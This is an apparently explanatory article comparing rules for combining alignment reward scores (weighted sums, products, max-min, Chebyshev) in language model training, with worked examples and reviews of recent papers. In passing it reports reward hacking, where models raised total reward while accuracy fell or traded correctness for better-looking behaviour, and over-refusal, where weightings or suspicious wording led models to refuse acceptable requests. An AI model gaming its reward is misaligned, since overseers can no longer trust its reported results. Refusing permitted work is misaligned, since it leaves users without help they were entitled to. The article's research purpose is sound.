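# Weighted sums, products and worst-case rules for combining AI alignment objectives

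## What does it mean to combine several objectives into one score?

Developers want AI assistants to meet several objectives at once. In research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, the usual objectives for language models are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These can conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a question about a dangerous chemical may also be the most harmful. Developers can measure each objective separately, but the usual training methods work with one number per answer. They therefore have to choose a formula, called an aggregation rule, to combine the measurements into one score.

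### How a language model learns from scores

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. It learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the rejected one. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its fine-tuned version.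 When there are several objectives, developers train a separate reward model for each.

A score can also come from a short program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or from another language model that grades qualities no program can check. In one experiment in *STAGE* (2026), a paper on training for many preferences at once, a large Qwen model grades every response on 15 criteria. Whatever its source, a score is the number a response gets on one objective, and higher is better.

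Why does training need a single number? The reason lies in the update itself. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace a large family of training algorithms back to one quantity, the average reward of the responses a model produces. To raise that average, the algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of

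R(y) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is a response, p(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The reward R(y) multiplies that direction, so a large reward produces a long step towards the response and a negative reward produces a step away from it. Three scores would give three multipliers for the same direction, but each update can use only one, so the scores must be combined.

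Many algorithms compare a response's reward with the rewards of alternative responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO, 2024) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average. When there are several objectives, a standard approach is to combine each response's scores first and compute the advantage from the total, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026).

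Developers can also combine objectives after the scoring stage. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine algorithms, four of which combine gradients, the directions in which the model would have to change to improve on each objective, rather than scores. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the objectives later still. It trains a separate variant of the model for each objective, plus one that captures failures on any of them, and blends the variants' predictions when the model writes. The blend also uses weights, so the developer still has to decide how much each objective counts.

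### Weights, common scales and Pareto-optimality

A weight is a number that represents how much an objective counts in a given aggregation rule. By convention, weights are never negative and add up to one, so three equally important objectives get a third each. Multiplying these weights by three makes each one equal to 1, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow and doesn't change any ranking under the rules below.

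Weights are of little use when the scores have different scales. If a reward model scores helpfulness from −10 to 10 and a grader scores harmlessness from 0 to 1, a sum with equal weights lets a shift of a tenth of the helpfulness range outweigh the whole difference between the safest response and the most dangerous one. Developers therefore normalize the scores to a common range. One way is to subtract the lowest value seen so far and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest, which puts every score between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) updates those two extremes during training. Lu and Jiang instead use rewards that already lie between 0 and 1. Normalization may not be enough, though. Liang and colleagues argue that reward signals differ in distribution and calibration as well as scale, which makes weights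 unreliable for controlling trade-offs.

Some comparisons need no weights. If one response is more helpful than another and just as honest and harmless, it is the better response on any view that values all three qualities. An option is Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no other available option is better on one objective and at least as good on all the rest. Removing the options that fail this test usually leaves several, each better than the others at something, and the aggregation rule has to rank them.

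### Four rules and three responses

Suppose a user asks how to come off a prescribed sedative quickly. Three possible responses have invented scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in that order. Response A (0.95, 0.95, 0.10) is a complete and accurate plan for stopping alone, which could put the user in hospital. Response B (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) is a cautious answer that omits a good deal and overstates some of the risks. Response C (0.85, 0.70, 0.40) explains how doctors reduce the dose, in slightly more detail than is safe and with slightly more confidence than the evidence supports. All three are Pareto-optimal. A's harmlessness score of 0.10 is a severe failure, meaning a very low score on one objective regardless of the others.

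Write s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for a response's scores on n objectives and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the weights. The weighted sum, which the technical literature also calls linear scalarization, is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

With every weight equal to 1, A comes first with 2.00, ahead of C with 1.95 and B with 1.80.

The Nash product multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

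For scores above zero, ranking options by this product is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms. C now wins with 0.238, against 0.216 for B and 0.090 for A. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, lists this formula beside the weighted sum as a way to combine rewards. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes as maximizing the product of each party's gains over the status quo. Measuring gains requires a zero point, the score that counts as no gain. The example uses a score of 0; with any other zero point, one would subtract it from each score before multiplying.

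Max-min ranks options by their lowest score:

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

B scores highest with 0.60, followed by C with 0.40 and A with 0.10. Economists call the equal-weight versions of these three formulas the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian social welfare functions. A social welfare function judges a whole society from the well-being of its members. *Balancing Act* (2024) applies the three functions to objectives instead of people, using them to choose among candidate reward functions that are each scored on several criteria.

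The Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from a reference point, a list of target scores z₁, z₂, …, zₙ. It finds the objective on which a response falls furthest below target, after weighting:

max[w₁(z₁ − s₁), w₂(z₂ − s₂), …, wₙ(zₙ − sₙ)]

The response with the smallest such shortfall ranks first. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, give the rule for losses, where lower is better, so they subtract in the opposite order. They note that the reference values are usually each objective's ideal value.

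The winner in the example depends on what counts as "ideal". If the targets are the best scores that any of the three responses attained (0.95, 0.95, 0.60), C wins because its largest shortfall is 0.25, on honesty, against 0.35 for B and 0.50 for A. If the targets are perfect scores (1, 1, 1), B wins with 0.40, against 0.60 for C and 0.90 for A. When all objectives have the same weight and the same target, the largest shortfall is always on the lowest score, so the rule ranks responses as max-min does. Smoothed versions of the rule use both kinds of target. Lu and Jiang set each target to the highest return observed so far in training, while *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* fixes a target slightly above 1, the top of its scale.

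| Response | Sum | Product | Lowest score | Largest shortfall from (0.95, 0.95, 0.60) | Largest shortfall from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95, 0.95, 0.10) | **2.00** | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) | 1.80 | 0.216 | **0.60** | 0.35 | **0.40** |
| C (0.85, 0.70, 0.40) | 1.95 | **0.238** | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.60 |

Bold marks the winner in each column. For the two shortfall columns, lower is better.

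### One response at a time, or on average

A model writes many responses, so the rule can combine scores either before or after averaging over responses. Per-response aggregation combines the scores of each response and then averages the results, while aggregation of averages averages each score over all responses and then combines those averages.

A weighted sum gives the same result whether the objectives are combined before or after averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For the other rules, the order can make a large difference, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) give a small example with two objectives and the Nash product. Two actions lead to lopsided outcomes, strong on opposite objectives, and each has a product of 9. A third action has a product of 16,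 so it is best when the product is calculated for each outcome. When the product is calculated from the averages, the best policy is to toss a coin between the first two actions, because their strengths even out and the product rises to 25, although each outcome is as lopsided as before. For an assistant, that would mean a good average record made up of answers that each fail somebody. Lu and Jiang's formal set-up for language models combines the objectives separately for each response, as does the comparison of A, B and C.

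### The common default, and the question it raises

The weighted sum is the common default in current multi-objective training. Liang and colleagues call it "the dominant practical workaround" for the problem that, in general, no single model maximizes every reward at once. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as widely used. Shen and colleagues cite the language model Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined automatic checks of answers with learned reward models and then added a reward for length, with an explicit weight. One baseline in *STAGE* uses a simple version that gives each of 15 grades a weight of one fifteenth. Some newer methods change the weights during training but still add the weighted scores at each step.

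Simplicity explains much of this popularity, but a single score loses information. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, object that a fixed weighting maps very different sets of scores to the same number. Any rule that returns a single number does this, but the rules differ in which responses they treat as equal. The sum treats response A as equal to a response that scores 0.67 on every objective. The product treats it as equal to one that scores about 0.45 on every objective, and max-min to one that scores 0.10.

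In training, such differences can change which responses become more probable. Suppose A, B and C form one GRPO group. If the reward is the sum, their advantages are about +0.98, −1.37 and +0.39, so the update makes A more probable and B less probable. With the product as the reward, the advantages are about −1.40, +0.53 and +0.87, and with the lowest score they are about −1.30, +1.14 and +0.16. Under either of these rules, the update makes A less probable and B more probable.

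The choice changed even though the weights were equal every time. Equal weights therefore don't fully describe how much a developer cares about each objective, because a weight has meaning only within a rule. Perhaps the rule is just a convenience, and a developer who dislikes that the sum selects A could get B or C by giving harmlessness more weight. Or perhaps choosing a rule is itself a value judgement about how far success on one objective can make up for failure on another, and no choice of weights can undo it.

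## When does a weighted sum accept a severe failure on one objective?

Response A came first under the weighted sum because its scores for helpfulness and honesty made up for a 0.10 on harmlessness. How large do such gains have to be to offset a severe failure, and can a developer prevent this by changing the weights?

### A constant exchange rate

Suppose a response loses one unit of score i and gains g units of score j, while its other scores stay the same. Its weighted sum changes by

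wⱼg − wᵢ

which is zero when g = wᵢ/wⱼ. The sum therefore gives up one unit of score i for wᵢ/wⱼ units of score j. If harmlessness has twice the weight of helpfulness, a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in harmlessness.

This exchange rate depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether harmlessness falls from 0.95 to 0.85 or from 0.15 to 0.05. The first drop might mean that the response left out a minor warning, while the second makes an already dangerous response more dangerous. A developer can set the rate as high as they like, but the same rate will apply at every level of harmlessness.

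Similar algebra covers changes on several objectives at once. If response Y scores L less than response X on objective k, Y still ranks higher when

(the total of wⱼ × gainⱼ over all the other objectives) > wₖ × L

Here gainⱼ is Y's score minus X's score on objective j, and it can be negative. With every weight equal to 1, A scores 0.30 lower than C on harmlessness, but 0.10 higher on helpfulness and 0.25 higher on honesty. These gains total 0.35, more than the 0.30 loss, so A has the higher weighted sum.

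As a weighted sum includes more objectives, smaller gains on each of the others can offset a failure on one. The baseline in *STAGE*, which weights 15 grades equally, is an extreme case. If a response drops from the top of the scale to the bottom on one criterion, it needs to rise by only a little over one fourteenth of the scale on each of the other 14 to get a higher total.

### What a higher weight can and cannot do

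A modest increase in the weight of harmlessness changes which of the three sedative responses scores highest. With the weights of helpfulness and honesty kept at 1, C overtakes A when the weight of harmlessness passes 1.17, and B overtakes C when it passes 1.75. These thresholds are 0.37 and 0.47 of the total weight.

Those thresholds hold only for these three responses, though. With harmlessness at 0.47 of the total, A still beats a vague and partly wrong reply that scores (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), although the vague reply is much safer. What weight would guarantee that a response at 0.10 on harmlessness loses to one at 0.40, whatever their other scores? The hardest case is a dangerous response that scores 1 on both other objectives against a safer one that scores 0 on both. If harmlessness has weight w, the other two weights add up to 1 − w, so the dangerous response gains 1 − w and loses 0.30w.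 The safer response wins only if

0.30w > 1 − w, that is, w > 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77

If the loss is L instead of 0.30, the threshold is 1/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for a fall from 1 to 0 and 0.91 for a fall of 0.1.

A weight of 0.77 also applies to safe responses. At that weight, a gain of 0.1 in harmlessness outweighs a loss of up to 0.33 on each of the other two objectives. For example, two answers to a question about tax deadlines might score (0.95, 0.95, 0.85) and (0.65, 0.65, 0.95), with harmlessness last. Both are safe and the first is far better, but the weighted sum is higher for the second, at 0.881 compared with 0.873. The developer wanted to be strict about dangerous responses and relaxed about safe ones, but a constant weight treats a change in harmlessness the same way in both cases.

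In practice the hardest case may be rare, since a useless and dishonest reply seldom competes with a brilliant one. If the gains on the other objectives never exceed 0.35, a weight of 0.54 is enough for the same guarantee. A developer who knows how the scores vary can therefore choose weights that work for the responses the model is likely to write. (Some Pareto-optimal responses, however, come first under no set of weights.)

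Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) took roughly this approach at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their total reward is the score from a helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum of grades from a language model, which estimates, for example, how likely a response is to contain disallowed content or criticize the user. To find the weights, they generated four responses to each safety-related prompt and ranked them according to their written policy. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden material. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each response's total reward was at least one point higher than that of any worse response. With their largest grader, the ideal response lost fewer than 2% of its comparisons with worse responses for every type of request.

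With the fitted weights, human evaluators still judged about 3% of the trained model's responses unsafe, against 6% for a model trained on helpfulness alone. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content. When they multiplied these weights by ten, the share of a smaller model's responses without disallowed content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%. The share of acceptable requests that the model answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%, a difference small enough to be noise. That share was 93.7% with the fitted weights, so the hand-set weights seemed to make the model more likely to refuse acceptable requests.

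### Weights during training

A developer can use the algebra to work out which response gets the higher reward, but not what a model will learn from that reward. Kim and colleagues warn in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that if a user considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may produce a model that behaves differently from what the user intended.

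In *GDPO*, for example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained a model to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. Staying short is much easier than being right, so they lowered the weight on length to make the model concentrate on correctness. With ordinary GRPO, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a hard set of competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

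This is probably because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so an objective affects the update only if the sampled responses differ on it. When every response in a group is wrong, correctness has no effect on the update, however large its weight. The remaining differences in reward all come from length. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. The same would happen with a safety score if every sampled response were equally dangerous.

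Liu and colleagues got more predictable results when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. Lowering the length reward's weight then steadily increased the share of over-long answers. With yes-or-no scores, the total reward is correctness plus the weighted product of correctness and length, so it is no longer a weighted sum of the two scores.

Giving an objective a higher weight can even make results worse. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language models to write formal descriptions of processes, one reward gave 60% of the weight to correct syntax. The syntax score was 0.662, against 0.926 under another reward design. The model had come to produce similar, rule-breaking outputs whatever the input. *SAVeR²* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, reports a milder version of the problem. It adds scores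 for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a base safety reward. Making one of the three weights four times as large as the others made training unstable, and equal weights gave the best results on two tests of resistance to harmful requests. Both results are consistent with the algebra, because a reward can rank responses as intended while training still fails to lead the model to the best ones.

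It also matters whether scores are normalized before or after they are added. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that when GRPO receives a sum, its updates depend only on the totals. Normalizing the totals also removes some of the differences between them. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses scored on two yes-or-no objectives. If one response fails both, the other gets the same advantage of about 0.71 whether it satisfies one objective or two. Their method normalizes each objective separately within the group, then adds the results.

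Dividing each objective's scores by their standard deviation within the group preserves more information, but it changes the exchange rate between objectives from group to group, because each score now counts in proportion to its weight divided by that standard deviation. A, B and C differ most on harmlessness, so a unit of harmlessness is worth only about 0.72 units of either other objective. Before a final rescaling, the advantages are about +1.08 for A, −1.24 for B and +0.16 for C, so A still wins, and by more than before. A severe failure by one response increases the spread of scores on that objective, which reduces the penalty for that failure.

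### The case for adding

Developers still add scores despite these problems, partly because a fixed weighted sum works with unmodified standard reinforcement learning algorithms, as Yuan and colleagues note. The weights are also easy to interpret, since the ratio of any two shows how much gain on one objective offsets a given loss on the other. Anyone who disagrees with that tradeoff can see it and dispute it.

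Adjusting the weights for each task doesn't necessarily help either. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compares a fixed set of weights with weights that a language model chooses for each task. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness scores differed by at most one point. *RUBAS* kept the fixed weights because they were simpler and easier to reproduce.

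Perhaps the best practical argument for a sum is that it gives partial credit. *AutoRule* (2025) scores a response by the share of rules on a list that it satisfies. Suppose there are ten rules and an untrained model satisfies each of them half of the time, independently of the others. Only about one response in a thousand will satisfy all ten. If the reward were zero for anything less, nearly every group of samples would get all zeros, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. With an average, which is a "dense" reward, a response that satisfies six rules scores higher than one that satisfies four, so training can start.

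Partial credit can also mislead a model. Yuan and colleagues saw total reward rise while the accuracy behind it fell from 26% to 9%. But a rule that never gives partial credit may prevent training from getting started. Theorems from welfare economics offer a more principled defence of adding scores, under assumptions about what the scores measure.

### What the trained model does with the total

So far we have only used the sum to rank responses. A trained model assigns probabilities to them, and the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model limits how far those probabilities can shift. We can calculate exactly what the final probabilities would be if training worked perfectly.

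Let p₀(y) be the probability that the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, gives response y. Let R(y) be the weighted sum of the response's scores, and β the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximize the average, over the model's own responses, of

R(y) − β log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

Because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), this is the same as

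−β log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

Rescale the quantity p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) so that it adds up to 1 over all responses. That changes the expression only by a constant. What remains is −β times the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities, an average that is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical. The best the model can do is therefore to match them:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp[(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)/β]

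The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each objective multiplies the probability by its own factor, exp(wᵢsᵢ/β). Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) use this in *MPO*. They prove that a developer who already has a separate model for each objective can get the combined policy without further reinforcement learning, by multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling.

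A score of 0 doesn't eliminate a response here, as it would under the Nash product, because it multiplies the response's probability by exp(0), which is 1. With a weight of one third and β = 0.1, an objective's factor rises from 1 at a score of 0 to about 28 at a score of 1. Total failure on one objective therefore lowers a response's probability by a factor of about 28 at most, and high scores on the other two objectives can easily make up for that.

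In the running example, with weights of one third, A's weighted sum is 0.667 and C's is 0.650. If A and C are equally probable before training and β = 0.1, the trained model is exp(0.0167/0.1) ≈ 1.18 times as likely to write A as C. If B is also equally probable before training and there are no other responses, the trained model's probabilities are about 42% for A, 36% for C and 22% for B. Using weights of 1 instead of one third wouldn't change the ranking, but it would have the same effect as dividing β by three, making A 1.65 times as likely as C.

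If the reference model were ten times less likely to write A than C, the trained model would still be about 8.5 times less likely to write A. A cautious reference model can therefore make it hard to see what the sum rewards, at least while the penalty is strong. At β = 0.01 and with equal starting probabilities, A's share rises to 84%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, in general, the model concentrates on the responses with the highest weighted sum as the penalty shrinks. It then does worse than it could for anyone whose preferred weights would produce a different winner.

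Raising the weight of harmlessness to 0.77 (with β back at 0.1) reduces A's share to about 3.5%. The penalty keeps that share above zero for any finite reward. At 3.5%, an assistant that answers millions of questions would still give many dangerous answers.

### How the sum became the default

The weighted sum came to language models from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where it was already the standard way to train on several rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used it as their baseline and objected mainly that every new set of weights needs another training run. They instead trained one model per reward and averaged the models' parameters, which gave similar trade-offs in tests on summarizing text. In 2024 Mu and colleagues added their rule grades to a helpfulness score, and a year later *AutoRule* did much the same with the share of its rules that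 a response satisfied. In February 2026, *Quark Medical Alignment* described mainstream methods as typically using either a fixed weighted sum or constraints on the objectives. Shen and colleagues also describe recent multi-objective rewards as weighted sums, including those for the reasoning model QwQ, whose developers combined automatic checks of mathematics and code with general reward models. At least one major developer, OpenAI, has moved away from adding. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that for GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a seriously unsafe response earned nothing, however helpful it was.

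## What changes when objectives are multiplied?

The Nash product multiplies the scores on all objectives, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero, as a zero on safety does in OpenAI's reward for GPT-5. It also penalizes low nonzero scores more heavily than a weighted sum does.

### An exchange rate that depends on the scores

Take a response whose scores are all above zero. If score i falls by a small amount ε, the whole product shrinks by a factor of about

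1 − wᵢε/sᵢ

A small gain g on score j multiplies the product by about 1 + wⱼg/sⱼ. The two changes cancel when wⱼg/sⱼ equals wᵢε/sᵢ, so the amount of score j that makes up for one unit of score i is

g/ε = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / (wⱼ/sⱼ)

Under a weighted sum, the exchange rate between objectives i and j is wᵢ/wⱼ at every level. Under a product, it also depends on the scores, and it grows without limit as score i approaches zero. With equal weights, the rate is sⱼ/sᵢ. If a response scores 0.95 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the rate is one to one. Response A scores 0.95 on helpfulness and 0.10 on harmlessness, so one unit of harmlessness is worth 9.5 units of helpfulness. At a harmlessness score of 0.01, it would be worth 95.

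For larger changes, ratios are easier to work with. With equal weights, halving one score cancels out doubling another. Since no score can exceed 1, a response often cannot make up for a very low score. If every weight is 1, the product cannot exceed the lowest score. A would therefore lose to C, whose product is 0.238, even if A were perfectly helpful and honest.

Multiplying the scores solves a problem that a constant weight could not. With harmlessness at 47% of the total weight, the sum still ranked A above the vague and partly wrong reply that scored (0.60, 0.50, 0.40). The product ranks the vague reply higher even with equal weights, by 0.120 to 0.090. It also ranks the better of the two safe answers about tax deadlines first, by 0.767 to 0.401. The sum ranked those two answers in the wrong order once harmlessness had enough weight to rule out dangerous responses.

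But the product penalizes unhelpfulness just as heavily. A flat refusal to discuss the sedative might score (0.05, 1, 1). Its sum is 2.05, slightly more than A's 2.00, but its product is 0.05, well below A's 0.090. With equal weights, then, the product ranks the dangerous plan above the refusal. Doubling the weight of harmlessness reverses this, because it squares A's 0.10 and leaves the refusal's 1 unchanged. If the refusal scored zero for helpfulness, its product would be zero under any positive weights, and it would still rank below A. A developer who multiplies scores therefore has to think carefully about how helpful a refusal is.

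### Products and sums of logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ) = w₁ log s₁ + … + wₙ log sₙ

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, which is why the two forms rank responses in the same order. In this form it is easier to see why low scores matter so much. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces the natural logarithm by 0.11, while a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 reduces it by 1.10, about ten times as much. At zero the logarithm is minus infinity. (Nash arrived at the product from a set of axioms about bargaining, rather than from this property.)

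A product and its logarithm always rank single responses the same way, but they can rank models differently. Training maximizes an average, and the model with the highest average product may not have the highest average logarithm. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first always yields a product of 4. The second starts with a product of 2, which has a 2/5 chance of doubling at each step and stops growing the first time it doesn't double. The second action has the higher average product, 6 against 4, but the lower average logarithm (in base 2), 5/3 against 2.

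Rewarding the product can favor a language model that occasionally fails severely. Suppose one model always writes responses with a product of 0.40, while another writes responses with a product of 0.90 half of the time and 0.01 the other half. The second model has the higher average product (0.455 versus 0.40) but the lower average natural logarithm (−2.36 versus −0.92). If the reward is the product itself, a severe failure lowers it by at most the value of the good response that the model could have written instead, whereas the loss under a logarithmic reward grows without limit as the product approaches zero.

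We can see the same difference in the probabilities that ideal training would produce. With the logarithm as the reward, and the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model, the formula from the last section becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × (s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ)^(1/β)

If A, B and C again start out equally probable, with weights of one third and β = 0.1, the product gives A a final probability of 9% and the logarithm of the product gives it about 2%, compared with 42% under the weighted sum. If A's harmlessness score were exactly zero, the product would reduce A's probability to about 0.1%, and the logarithm would reduce it to zero.

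### Negative scores, zeros and slow starts

Many reward models give negative scores, and multiplying these can rank responses wrongly. A response that scores −3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness gets a reward of 12, more than one that scores 3 on both. If only harmlessness is negative, every gain in helpfulness lowers the reward.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related problem in robotics. When a robot violated a constraint, its reward was scaled down, but so were its penalties, which made them smaller exactly when the robot did something unsafe. The remedy was to rewrite every penalty as a positive reward with an upper limit. Developers of language models can likewise rescale scores to run from 0 to 1, but they then have to decide what counts as zero, and the product's rankings depend on that decision.

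A zero on one objective removes the training signal from the rest, because the effect of a small change in one score is proportional to the product of all the others. If two responses both score zero for harmlessness but only one is honest, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about honesty from comparing them.

Developers sometimes want a zero on one objective to cancel the reward for the others, which multiplication does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a weighted sum that combined correctness with a reward for grounding answers in evidence and penalties for cost and redundancy. The other terms counted whether or not the answer was right, so the model could give up correctness for better-looking behaviour. The account calls the sum "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one".

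Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out how this happens under GRPO. Let R be the reward for the task and S a score for brevity, both between 0 and 1, and write μ for the average over a group of responses. If the developer adds λS to R, a response's reward differs from the group's average by

(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

Brevity counts by the same amount λ however bad the answer is. If the developer multiplies, the difference is

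R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − cov(R, S)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together. Brevity now counts in proportion to R, so a short wrong answer gains little or nothing from being short. In their experiments, every additive penalty they tried quickly made responses shorter and worse, while task performance kept improving with the product.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. In the earlier coin-toss example, the product of the averages is 25 and the covariance is −16, so the average of the products is 9. Multiplying response by response therefore favours models whose good scores occur in the same response.

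The same property can make it hard to start training. A product of yes-or-no scores gives no partial credit, so nearly every group of samples gets all zeros, as with the list of ten rules described earlier. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward that was all-or-nothing because the model had to match the reference answer exactly, not because scores were multiplied. With groups of only four responses, the task reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps. When the reward instead measured how many words the model's answer shared with the reference, it averaged 0.23 by the fifth step.

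Graded scores should help a product in the same way. Three scores of 0.3 multiply to 0.027, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can learn as long as the products differ, even slightly. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared a product and a weighted sum of the same components on mathematics problems. Both finished at about the same level, and the product improved slightly faster at first. Slow starts are therefore a risk mainly when scores are often exactly zero.

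Developers can avoid exact zeros by setting a minimum above zero for each factor. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards models for efficient reasoning, multiplies the reward by 1 − λr for each kind of unhelpful step, where r measures how much of the reasoning consists of such steps and λ is below 1, so no single fault can reduce the reward to zero. But the minimum also limits the penalty. With λ = 0.8, the worst possible result on one factor divides the reward by five, and a response could make up for that by doing well elsewhere.

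*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, adds up −log(1 − h + 0.000001) over four kinds of harm, where h is the estimated probability of each. The constant 0.000001 acts as a floor inside the logarithm, so each kind adds at most about 13.8. Without it, certain harm of any kind would make the total infinite.

Products are also sensitive to grading errors, especially at low scores, where they penalize responses most. If a grader gives 0.15 to a response that deserves 0.10, the product rises by half, while the same error at 0.90 changes it by about 6%. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which multiplies scores for a model's decision to reason, its reasoning and its answer, found that language models struggle to give consistent fine-grained grades, and got better results with yes-or-no scores. A product of yes-or-no scores is equivalent to a logical AND, since it is 1 if a response passes every test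 and 0 otherwise.

### Safe-completion training at OpenAI

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show the weakness of this approach with a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. Many questions about biology or computer security are also "dual-use", meaning that the answers have both legitimate and harmful applications.

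Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples in which a model consults OpenAI's written policy and then chooses between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt gets two scores from 0 to 1. A safety score of 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between are for minor or borderline ones. The reward is

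r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety.

A response can score highly on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way, such as explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. A good refusal can therefore earn a high reward, while a bare "I can't help with that" earns little.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the formula strictly enforces those constraints only for severe violations. Extra helpfulness can still make up for a small violation. For example, a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.8, which is more than the 0.7 earned by a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7.

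The main test compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse and the other learned safe completion. A second test compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two models differ in many other respects. The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, around two-thirds of them about illicit activities. Each model answered every prompt four times. A language model then judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

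In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe only on malicious prompts about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably minor, since safe-completion models' unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

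A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless to check for needless refusals. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

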